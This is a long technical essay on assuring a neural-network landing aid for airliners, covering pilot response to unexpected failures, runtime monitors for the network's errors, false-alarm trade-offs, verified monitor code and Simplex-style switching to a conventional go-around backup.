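The crew of Air France flight 447 had more time. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. None of the systems involved used machine learning.

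According to the NTSB, the French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked probes from the successive failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure. They recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning to make such situations easier to understand. Extra time alone would not have saved the crew, who already had minutes to respond, compared with seconds for a pilot at 100 feet. Response time includes the time taken to recognise the failure, which has no upper limit if the crew does not recognise it.

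### Surprise in the simulator

Accidents are a biased sample, because investigators rarely study crews who cope with a failure. Simulator experiments can give several pilots the same failure and vary only whether they expect it. Researchers distinguish startle, a brief reflex to something sudden such as a loud bang, from surprise, which occurs when events do not fit what the pilot expected. A landing network whose output drifts slowly might not startle the pilot but could still surprise them.

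Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots met stalls, wind shear and engine failures, sometimes as presented in their training and sometimes unexpectedly. Their responses to the familiar versions were good and similar, but those to the unexpected versions were worse and varied widely. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from expected and unexpected stalls. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

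Both experiments used small groups, and neither involved a learned function. They still cast doubt on any response time measured in pilots who know what is about to happen. Both also used failures that airlines already train for, so pilots' responses could well vary more in a failure that training doesn't cover.

Newer experiments examined a different weakness, the loss of the second pilot. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot of a long-haul airliner sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines a literature review, interviews with industry, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

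Some of the experimental results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire as well during a single-pilot period as outside one, and pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. The researchers found no effect of sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, on crews who had to wake the second pilot early, although earlier research suggests the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. They warned that one experiment had few participants.

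Other results showed what the second pilot contributes. Crews found it hard to work as a team again after one pilot had been asleep, and pilots flying alone reported being bored throughout. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody noticed the error until the other pilot returned to the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues concluded that, for several kinds of failure, a single pilot would need a system or procedure to cross-check decisions for the operation to be equally safe.

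EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs, as AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported. According to FLYING's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*, the agency wants more work on pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs. The lack of evidence for equal safety does not prove that the operation is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support the lone pilot, so nobody could assess how well those systems would work.

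The study covers cruise, where a pilot usually has more time than on approach. It is still relevant to the landing network, because one pilot normally flies the approach while the other monitors. An engineer who assumes that "the pilot" will notice a drift is usually relying on either of two people to notice it. If only one is awake, a drift is less likely to be noticed, and an incapacitated pilot cannot respond.

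### What changes with a learned function

The pilot-response delays used in certification come from experience with conventional autopilots, whose failures pilots can recognise by type. The FAA sorts these failures into sudden full movements of a control, slow drifts and oscillations. It also warns in its circular that its criteria for autopilot use reflect traditional systems, and that new technology may require additional criteria. The new features of a landing network mostly lengthen the time a pilot needs to recognise a failure.

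A neural network's wrong answer can look plausible, as when it places the runway 300 metres too close, whereas a failed airspeed probe may give an impossible reading. To notice the network's error, pilots must compare the display with the outside view or another instrument, and they have little reason to do this carefully when nothing seems wrong.

A network's failures also may not follow a pattern that a pilot could learn. It might locate the runway correctly at a hundred airports, but misplace it at one of them in low winter sun. Even Daedalean's engineers needed an experiment to discover how their network's behaviour changed close to the runway at Buochs. A line pilot could hardly have predicted that change, and no checklist would cover it. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists two related problems among the main challenges for certification: people's limited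 ability to understand a model's behaviour, and the sharing of authority between people and machines.

The longer a network performs well, the harder it becomes for a pilot to catch its errors. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 landings, and a pilot makes 200 landings a year for 30 years. Over those 6,000 landings, the pilot has about a 6% chance of ever seeing such an error. Most pilots would reasonably come to trust the network, but that trust would make them slower to suspect an error when one occurred. Making errors ten times rarer would cut the chance of seeing one to about 0.6%, and the few pilots who saw one would be even less ready for it. The improvement would still be worth having, because there would be fewer errors to catch, but the engineer could not assume that pilots would catch the same share of them.

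### Shortening the response, and what it costs

Designers can shorten some parts of the response time, though each method costs something.

Alerting the crew when the aircraft is 10 feet off the centreline instead of 25 reduces detection time by about 1.8 seconds at the example's drift speed. But if the aircraft normally wanders around the centreline with a standard deviation of 8 feet, it would be more than 10 feet off about 21% of the time and more than 25 feet off about 0.2%. The earlier alert would therefore sound on many normal approaches. Each false alert may cause an unnecessary go-around, and crews who hear too many learn to ignore them.

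A display that shows the approaching limit of the operational design domain can give the crew much more time. Suppose the network needs a certain visibility and the cameras show at 1,000 feet that haze is thickening towards that limit. The aircraft is then 81 seconds from the ground, and the crew can go around or take over calmly. The FAA's circular describes a similar idea for conventional autopilots, called "bark before bite", in which the crew should get a warning before the autopilot disengages if the aircraft will lurch when it does. For a network, the designer needs a reliable way to measure how close conditions are to the limit. The airline would also have to accept some unnecessary diversions, and the display would not help with errors inside the domain.

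Keeping a pilot's hands on the controls and thrust levers during the last few hundred feet of an approach shortens the time between recognising a failure and acting on it. The FAA accepts that a pilot who is steering through the autopilot will begin to recover as soon as the failure is recognised. But the pilot may still take just as long to notice a slow drift. The pilot also has less freedom to do other work, so an airline that bought the network to reduce workload on approach would lose part of that benefit.

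The pilot also needs a clear way to override the function. CS 25.1329 requires a quick-disconnect control for each pilot on the control wheel, with a disconnection warning that crews can see and hear and cannot confuse with any other. It also requires that pushing against the autopilot not create an unsafe condition. The MAX accidents suggest two further requirements for a learned function. First, an override should last until the pilot cancels it. The pilots' trim switches stopped MCAS for only 5 seconds. Second, an override should disable as little else as possible. The cutout switches disabled the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS. The drawback of a lasting override is that a pilot can switch off a function that was working correctly, and it will stay off until the pilot cancels the override. For a landing network, that is usually tolerable if the pilot can see the runway, but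 in fog it may leave the aircraft with no guidance.

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, John Rushby complains that current automation tends to disconnect without warning when conditions become difficult, leaving the pilot with the problem. A structured handover would address this. Human pilots hand over with set phrases, "your airplane" and "my airplane", so that somebody is always flying, and Rushby argues that automation should do at least this much. But automation that waits for the pilot's confirmation has to keep flying in the meantime, so it must cope with the same difficulties that would have made it disconnect. Rushby adds that such a mode lies outside standard certification concepts, and that it must not engage by accident or become an excuse for weak automation.

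At 100 feet there is no time for a spoken handover. The autopilot could instead begin the go-around, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does for some fighter pilots, and hand over the aircraft once it is climbing. The pilot would still be useful, but the first few seconds would not depend on a human response. This would require a second source of guidance that works when the network does not.

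None of these measures shows how quickly real crews will respond. To find out, the manufacturer needs to run trials with ordinary airline pilots who do not expect the failure. According to the NTSB, a joint FAA and industry study in 2002 found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB was still asking for better methods in 2019.

Such trials are expensive because each pilot can be properly surprised only once or twice, and the number of pilots limits what the results can support. If $n$ pilots all respond in time, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate $p$ is below

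$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 20 surprised pilots all respond in time, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as about 14%, or one in seven, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, the manufacturer would need about 300 surprised pilots to all respond in time. A safety case that assumes the pilot will miss only one failure in 1,000 would need about 3,000 pilots, which is hardly practical. Trials can therefore justify some reliance on the pilot, but much less than the targets for severe failures require.

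### How far to rely on the pilot

Pilots' organisations think the evidence supports keeping two pilots. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argued in a paper for the UN's aviation agency that automation can add safety when it assists two pilots but cannot make up for removing one. The federation has a professional interest in the outcome, but EASA's finding on reduced crews is consistent with its position. There is also good evidence that people can handle unforeseen failures. The Lion Air crew that landed safely dealt with a fault whose symptoms the aircraft's designers had not expected. A pilot can invent a response to such a fault, whereas a network and its monitor respond only in ways that engineers have prepared.

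By contrast, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that supervising a reliable machine is a poor job for a person. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but leaves them to watch for rare events and take control at the hardest moment. Her description fits the bored lone pilots in EASA's study and the crew of Air France 447, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The NTSB cites a general view among industry experts that designers should limit the consequences of any human error.

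Accounting for the time available reduces the conflict between the two arguments. In the strongest examples of pilots rescuing an aircraft, they spent minutes diagnosing the problem and improvising, and a person is probably the best safeguard available for that kind of work. A silent error at 50 feet leaves no time for either. It requires a fast, correct, predetermined response, and people are not good at giving one while watching a machine that almost never fails.

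For the example airliner in clear daylight, an engineer could reasonably count on the pilots down to about 200 feet, if trials with surprised crews support this and the assessment claims no more reliability than the trials showed. At 100 feet, the pilots would help on many approaches, but the calculated margin is too small for the safety case to depend on them. At 50 feet, they cannot be the safeguard. In fog, the minimum height is higher because the pilots have to wait for an alert from equipment that does not share the network's error.

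## Detecting that the machine-learning function has gone wrong

Close to the ground or in fog, the crew depends on a monitor to detect that the landing network is wrong. The monitor's designer first has to choose whether it will check the picture, the network's internal description of that picture, the runway corners the network reports and its uncertainty about them, or the aircraft's resulting motion. Each check catches different failures at a different time.

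| What the monitor checks | What it catches | What it misses | When it can raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: the picture and the flight conditions | Fog, darkness, a dirty lens, an approach outside the operational design domain | Wrong answers to ordinary-looking pictures | Before the network answers, sometimes a minute ahead |
| Internal state | Pictures in which the network found no runway features | Features found in the wrong place | Within one picture, a fraction of a second |
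| Stated uncertainty | Pictures that the network rates as difficult | Confident errors | Within one picture |
| Output | Impossible runway shapes, sudden jumps, disagreement with another position source | Plausible errors, if there is no second source | Within one picture for a bad shape, seconds for a slow drift |
| The aircraft's motion | Any error that takes the aircraft off its path | Errors too small to stand out from normal wandering | Last: after about 3 seconds for a 25-foot drift in the landing example |

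Checking the aircraft's motion is the most general method because it does not require knowing how the network fails. But it can detect a failure only after the aircraft has started going the wrong way, and it needs a position source other than the network.

### Checking the picture and the flight conditions

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in a landing picture. One checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, using position and attitude from other sensors rather than the picture. It compares six values with fixed limits, such as a path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and a bank of no more than 10 degrees. Engineers can verify rules like these like any other software, but defining a domain that matches the data is harder.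 When Dario and colleagues applied theirs to a public set of 12,212 training pictures, only about 64% fell inside it, and they removed the rest before training.

Fog on the runway doesn't change the aircraft's position or attitude, so those rules cannot detect it. Another monitor therefore checks for pictures unlike the training pictures, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. It measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and flags the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. If each check flagged 1% of normal pictures, the four together could flag up to 4%.

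The remaining monitor runs after the network. It compares values from one of the network's last layers with the ranges that correct detections produced in training, and rejects a detection if its values fall outside those ranges.

A network can be right about an unfamiliar picture, and according to *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), it often gets some of its training examples wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, because very good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

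Those scores are also hard to turn into a detection rate. Engineers can measure false alarms by running a monitor on many normal pictures, but they cannot collect a representative sample of everything outside the domain. For that reason, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that an absolute detection rate cannot reasonably be justified for advanced detectors. Simple checks on known conditions are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, a road vehicle is approved only for Germany, and leaving the country accounts for half of all use outside its domain. A position check that catches 99% of those cases covers 49.5% of the total, although the estimate of one half must still be justified.

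### Predicted uncertainty and a test from satellite navigation

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by Airbus, combines checks on the network's stated uncertainty with checks on its output. The network receives a 224-by-224-pixel image crop containing the runway. For each of the four runway corners, it predicts a position $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, where $\sigma$ estimates the likely error on that image.

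No label tells the network what $\sigma$ should be, so the training penalty has to teach it. For one coordinate with true value $y$, the standard form of this penalty is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

The first term penalizes any error more heavily when $\sigma$ is small, and the second term grows with $\sigma$. The total penalty is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the real errors.

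Uncertainties are calibrated if outcomes occur as often as predicted. With normally distributed errors, about 68% of the true positions should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and about 95% within two. On validation pictures, the network came close, but its standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest enlarging each by about 20%. A well-calibrated network can still be useless for landing if its uncertainties are always large. The typical standard deviation here was about 1 pixel.

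The researchers trained on 10,093 pictures and validated on 1,261. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the standard image network used, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All versions processed 30 to 60 pictures per second on a consumer laptop. These figures do not cover finding the runway in the full camera picture, because the researchers supplied crops that already contained it.

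Calibration on familiar pictures does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Outside the training data, the network can place a corner badly wrong and still give a small $\sigma$, so a monitor that only reads $\sigma$ would accept the error. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a test from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all the signals agree on one position. Runway corners offer a similar surplus, and the test uses it as follows:

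1. Find the camera position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, given the runway's known dimensions. Corners with a large $\sigma$ count for less.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear from that position.
3. Take the differences between the calculated and predicted corners, divide each by its $\sigma$, and add up the squares.
4. Reject the prediction if the sum $s$ exceeds a threshold $T$.

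Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the camera's position and attitude use up six of them, which leaves two spare. If the errors really follow the predicted distributions, $s$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability of rejecting a sound prediction is

$$P(s > T) = e^{-T/2}$$

A threshold of 13.8, for example, rejects one sound prediction in 1,000.

The researchers tried out the test by imitating a common mistake of the network, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position fits such a runway, and the sums for the altered predictions were clearly separate from the normal ones. The study shows this separation in a plot but gives no missed-detection or false-alarm rate, and it covers only this one large error.

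With only two spare coordinates, the test can miss a large class of errors. If all four corners move together, the result can look like an ordinary runway seen from a slightly different place, and $s$ stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect corner errors that are perfectly correlated. The leftward drift in the landing example could be an error of this kind, and so could locking on to a parallel runway of the same size. Catching either one requires a second position source.

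### Looking inside the network

Valentin and colleagues (2026) examined the internal state of a later landing network, which describes each patch of the picture with 384 numbers. They broke these descriptions down into combinations of up to eight patterns from a dictionary of 512, then sorted the patterns into two groups. Their pictures came from four sources that look quite different, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They classed a pattern as content (something to do with runways) if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it was active more often in some sources than others. The content patterns they displayed responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon. The style patterns responded to textures and rendering faults.

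Content patterns made up about 82% of what the output relied on, measured by weight and activity. That is reassuring, but the figure does not distinguish a good network from a worse one. A version trained from scratch scored 80%, although its median error on test pictures was higher, at 3.2 pixels compared with 1.9.

The researchers then built a monitor using only 34 of the 512 patterns. It rejects a picture by default, and each of these patterns, when active, can only make it more likely to accept the picture. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means it scores a random picture with a runway higher than a random picture without one 96% of the time.

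This does not yet make it usable in an aircraft. The researchers made the bad examples by cropping out all four runway corners, which is much easier to spot than a visible runway with its corners in the wrong place. The score of 0.96 is also less impressive at the false-alarm rates airlines would need. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that rejected one good picture in 1,000 would catch only about 27% of the cropped pictures. The method is more useful to engineers reviewing a network before flight, because it shows which runway features the network failed to find.

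The study calls its approach "out-of-model-scope" detection. Guérin and colleagues had already used that term differently in 2022, for inputs that the model gets wrong, so a method that does well under one definition may not do well under the other.

### NASA's centreline tracker

NASA researchers have combined many simple checks in a monitor for a system that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway at low speed. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple conventional controller uses those estimates to steer. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes the monitor, and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes an extended version.

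Most of the work happens before the aircraft moves, when a statistical program called SYSAI runs the tracker in a flight simulator under varying conditions, such as starting position, heading and time of day. Each run takes about three minutes, so the program cannot try every combination. It fits a model made of regression trees to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, concentrating on poorly explored conditions and on the boundary between safe and unsafe ones. Engineers turn the boundaries it finds into rules, and a second program, R2U2, checks them on board, typically once or ten times a second. If a rule is broken, a switch selects another network or a conventional fallback.

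In the simulations with varied starting positions and headings, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. The tracker performed well only from about 9:00 to 13:00. The designers had trained it on pictures taken at 9:00, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture. The 2024 monitor therefore has a rule allowing operation only between 9:00 and 14:30. Even that window seems too long, since the same paper reports that performance drops after 14:00.

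Dirt on most parts of the lens did little harm, but dirt in a few areas, such as near the horizon, did a lot. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to it only when dirt appears in one of those areas, so dirt elsewhere does not shut down a network that is still working.

The researchers tested the tracker only in simulation and did not report missed-detection or false-alarm rates for the monitor. Some of the monitor's rules rely on the network they are supposed to check. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right edge and still pointing right after several seconds, but it takes both the position and the heading from the network's output. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is centred, this rule never triggers.

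### False alarms, missed detections and waiting

Suppose a fleet makes 5,000 landings a day and every alarm on approach leads to a go-around. At one false alarm per 1,000 approaches, the fleet flies about five needless go-arounds a day, or roughly 1,800 a year. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 landings, as in the earlier example, one occurs about every 20 days. Crews would receive about 100 false alarms for each dangerous error, so they would have good reason to doubt a correct alarm.

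A looser threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed errors. The table shows results of the RAIM-style test for an error whose detectable part is five standard deviations, or roughly 5 pixels. It assumes that disturbances such as haze affect every picture on an approach in the same way, so the monitor in effect makes one decision per approach.

| False alarms | Needless go-arounds in the fleet | Threshold $T$ | Dangerous errors missed |
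|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 approaches | 50 a day | 9.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 approaches | 5 a day | 13.8 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 approaches | 1 every two days | 18.4 | 21% |

These rates depend on the calibration. If the real errors are 20% larger than the network predicts and nobody corrects for it, the threshold of 13.8 produces about 41 needless go-arounds a day instead of five. Enlarging every $\sigma$ too much produces fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

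If the disturbances instead vary randomly from one picture to the next, waiting for a second bad picture greatly reduces false alarms. At ten pictures per second, an approach from 1,000 feet involves about 810 checks. A monitor that wrongly rejected one picture in 1,000 would raise a false alarm on more than half of all approaches. Requiring two bad pictures in a row would cut that to about one approach in 1,200 and delay detection by a tenth of a second.

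A glint may spoil one picture, but a patch of haze can last for seconds, and a monitor can ignore it only by waiting longer than it lasts. Under NASA's rules, the monitor waits 2 seconds before responding to an implausible heading estimate and about 10 seconds before responding to a persistent heading error. In a 2023 version of their paper, He and Schumann also require 10 seconds of poor picture quality before one of the switches between networks. At a taxi speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves about 28 feet sideways in 10 seconds, which usually leaves it on the runway. In the same time, the landing airliner, 2 degrees off course, would move 82 feet sideways and cross the runway's edge.

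If the monitor waits 2 seconds during the approach, it uses a third of the time left at 100 feet and all of it at 50 feet. Designers can make the wait depend on height. At 500 feet, where about 38 seconds are left, the monitor can wait 3 seconds for haze to clear. Below 200 feet it has to act within a fraction of a second, so the airline has to accept more false alarms.

Requiring a long run of consecutive flagged pictures is also a poor way to detect errors. If the monitor catches an error in 92% of pictures, and the misses are random, it will flag all of the first ten pictures only 43% of the time, and each miss restarts the count. Requiring flags on eight of the last ten pictures would detect the error by the tenth picture 96% of the time.

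The right balance depends on what the aircraft does after an alarm. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, compared a drone that uses monitored learned components to find a safe landing area with a drone that opens a parachute when it detects a failure. The drone that looked for a landing area appeared much safer, but a parachute is a much cruder fallback than an airliner's go-around.

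### Monitors that share the network's mistakes

A monitor adds little protection against a fault that also affects the monitor. If ice covers the camera window, a second network that uses the same camera receives the same spoiled picture. NASA's clock rule would still work, because it doesn't use the camera.

Shared training data is harder to notice. Suppose the labels for one airport put the start of the runway in the wrong place. The network learns the wrong position, and a monitor trained on the same labels accepts it as normal. The RAIM-style test has some protection because it uses the runway's surveyed dimensions, but engineers may have produced the labels from the same survey. The designer therefore has to trace each monitor's information back to the sensor, the database and the labels. The later calculation of the combined risk also depends on how much the network and the monitor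 share.

### Monitors that are wrongly built

A monitor is software, and a mistake in it can remove the protection without anyone noticing. For example, the text of the 2025 landing study describes a monitor that should reject a prediction when the sum $s$ is too large. The printed algorithm converts $s$ into a probability density, which is low when $s$ is large, and then rejects the prediction if the density is *above* a threshold. A monitor that followed this algorithm exactly would accept the most inconsistent corners and reject the most consistent ones. This is probably a misprint, and the study's plots of $s$ do not depend on it.

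Even when a monitor's design is right, its code may not match that design. Researchers at NASA and the software company Galois have worked on this problem. NASA engineers write monitors in Copilot, a language that describes the conditions to check as streams of values over time. A compiler translates this into C, a common language for embedded software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each translation.

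The tool represents the description and the C program as states that change one step at a time. It proves that they start in matching states and that every step keeps them matching, whatever the inputs, so both raise the same alarms at the same moments. The tool can also prove that the C program cannot crash from a memory error.

CopilotVerifier found several bugs in the compiler. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, although the language defines it as 0. A monitor that used the sign to tell left from right would have reported that an aircraft exactly on the centreline was to one side of it. Engineers have since used the tool on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite-navigation signal.

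The proof assumes that the compiler correctly turns the C code into machine code and that the code responding to an alarm does not interfere with the monitor's memory. For arithmetic on decimal numbers, it checks that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but does not check the results. Most importantly, the proof covers only whether the code matches the description, which Scott and colleagues distinguish from whether the description is what the engineers intended. If someone wrote the reversed landing test in Copilot, the tool would correctly prove that the C code was reversed too. Engineers would have to find that mistake by other means, such as giving the monitor runway corners they know are wrong and checking that it rejects them.

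## Switching to a conventional backup in time

Once a monitor rejects the landing network's output, a pilot or another system has to fly the aircraft, and a pilot may react too slowly close to the ground. Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a monitor automatically hands control to a backup function before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The backup is a simpler controller developed by conventional methods. For the landing network, it could be an automatic go-around that levels the wings and climbs on the runway's known heading without using the camera.

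### From Simplex to an industry standard

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the approach to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, which proposed the name "Simplex architecture", and to a 2001 paper in which the computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace. Sha's design pairs a high-performance controller, which may contain errors, with a simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The high-performance controller normally flies the aircraft, but if one of its commands might make the aircraft unstable, the system rejects it and the simpler controller takes over.

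Engineers who use this design must prove that the simple controller can recover the aircraft and that the switch happens early enough, but not that the complex controller is always right. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one. The Boeing 777's flight controls, which use no machine learning, follow a similar plan. Boeing wrote the normal control software specially for that aircraft and based a secondary controller on the older 747's control laws.

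In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into a standard for drones called F3269. The second edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as the active version. Its drafters had drones in mind, although they note that it may suit some aspects of crewed aircraft. The standard divides the system into these parts:

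| Part | What it does | In the landing example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally supplies the commands, without accepted assurance evidence | The network and the autopilot mode that follows it |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other assured parts use them | Rejects a radio height that does not fit the descent rate |
| Monitor | Detects behaviour that could take the aircraft past its limits and selects the source of commands | Compares the flight path with satellite position and radio height |
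| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects either the network's mode or the go-around to the controls |
| Backup (ASTM's "recovery function") | Keeps the aircraft within its limits, using only checked data | Automatic go-around |

If a system has several backups, the monitor needs a fixed rule for prioritizing them, such as choosing the one with the least risky outcome. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot for small aircraft that keeps learning in flight, backed up first by a conventional recovery function and then by the pilot. A drone's backup can be much cruder. In a cargo-drone study by the German Aerospace Center, the system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated one.

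Every part in the table except the complex function needs conventional assurance. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these parts need the assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. If a landing function's failure could destroy the aircraft, its monitor, switch and backup therefore need level A. The standard lets the network itself remain "unassured".

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual rules for airliners are stricter. Under current development practice, a learned function inside a level A wrapper still needs at least level C, and designers can claim that reduction only once in the whole design. The wrapper must also detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues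 think that separating the monitor from the learned function can meet the last requirement, but they find it unclear whether a learned function can meet the others.

Even a reduction to level C would be valuable, because EASA does not initially intend to accept trained items at levels A and B. The requirement to detect every failure is probably the harder obstacle. Monitoring the aircraft's motion makes this requirement easier to meet, because it works whatever error the network made.

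Where designers draw the boundary of the complex function also affects the cost. A landing network usually receives an image that ordinary software has cropped and rescaled. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the monitor uses the same image, that software must meet the monitor's level of assurance. They also doubt the common assumption that a monitor for a learned function will be much cheaper to develop than the function itself.

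Following F3269 does not guarantee approval. The standard states that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions when the committee wrote it. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The agency works with companies through issue papers tailored to each project and plans to use industry standards where appropriate. In Europe, EASA excludes AI from one of its published means of compliance for medium-risk drones and requires a separate demonstration.

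F3269 could become an FAA-accepted standard under a proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises manufacturers to prepare for consensus standards that the FAA accepts. DRONELIFE (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in August 2026. None of these documents establishes that F3269 is sufficient for a learned function on an airliner.

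### The recoverable region

An aircraft can be within all its safety limits when it is already too late to prevent a crash. For example, an aircraft descending through 50 feet at 100 feet per second has not yet hit the ground, but it will in half a second. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup can still recover the aircraft from its present state.

Let $x$ be the aircraft's state, including its height, position, speed, sink rate and bank. Let $S$ be the set of states within the safety limits, and let $W$ be the set of disturbances, such as gusts, that the designers have to allow for. If the backup takes over in state $x$ and the disturbance is $w$, then $\varphi_b(t; x, w)$ is the aircraft's state $t$ seconds later. The recoverable region is

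$$R = \{\, x : \varphi_b(t; x, w) \in S \ \text{ for every } t \ge 0 \text{ and every } w \in W \,\}$$

Because the condition must hold for every $t$, it excludes a backup that misses the ground but stalls the aircraft ten seconds later. In practice, because fuel is limited, engineers calculate only until the aircraft reaches a safe state, such as level flight at a few thousand feet. ASTM uses "safe state" more loosely, for any condition within acceptable limits. The aircraft at 50 feet in the example would meet that definition if the only limit were contact with the ground, but it is outside $R$.

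The region is specific to one backup on one aircraft. Ice or extra weight makes it smaller, and a stronger pull-up makes it larger. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a report funded by NASA and the FAA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) worked out such regions for the automatic landing of a hypothetical electric aircraft. One of their plots shows the states from which the aircraft can reach a target state within 2 seconds.

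A recoverable state is of little use if no monitor can tell when to switch. ASTM therefore defines the conditions that the whole system covers as

$$D_\text{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{backup},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Big)$$

Each $D_\text{backup}$ is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that one backup works, and each $D_\text{monitor}$ is the set in which they have shown that one monitor works. Suppose the go-around works in any visibility, but the monitor depends on satellite positioning. If the satellite signal fails, the approach is outside the covered conditions, even if the go-around would still work. Nagarajan and colleagues would have the designer add another monitor that works in those conditions or prohibit the operation there.

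### When to switch

Suppose the monitor decides every $T$ seconds whether to switch to the backup, and the backup's commands take effect $\delta$ seconds after a decision to switch. If the monitor leaves the network in control at time $t$, its next decision is at $t + T$, so the backup cannot affect the aircraft before $t + T + \delta$. Until then, the aircraft may follow whatever the network commands.

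Let $\text{Reach}(x, \tau)$ be the set of all states that the aircraft could pass through during the next $\tau$ seconds, given any command that the network is able to issue and any disturbance in $W$. The monitor should switch to the backup whenever

$$\text{Reach}(x,\, T + \delta) \not\subseteq R$$

In words, it switches if the aircraft could leave the recoverable region during one more decision period plus the switching delay.

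To see why this works, suppose the check passes at one decision and fails at the next. The backup takes control $\delta$ seconds after the failed check, which is $T + \delta$ seconds after the successful one. The successful check covered exactly that interval, so the backup starts from a recoverable state. By the definition of $R$, it then keeps the aircraft within its limits. The argument depends on an earlier successful check, so the system must not engage the network until the check has passed once.

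The monitor has only an estimate of the aircraft's state. If the radio altimeter may be off by up to 5 feet, the check has to hold for every height within 5 feet of the reading. Calculating every reachable state in flight can also be too slow, so engineers may work out a simpler, more cautious boundary beforehand and store it.

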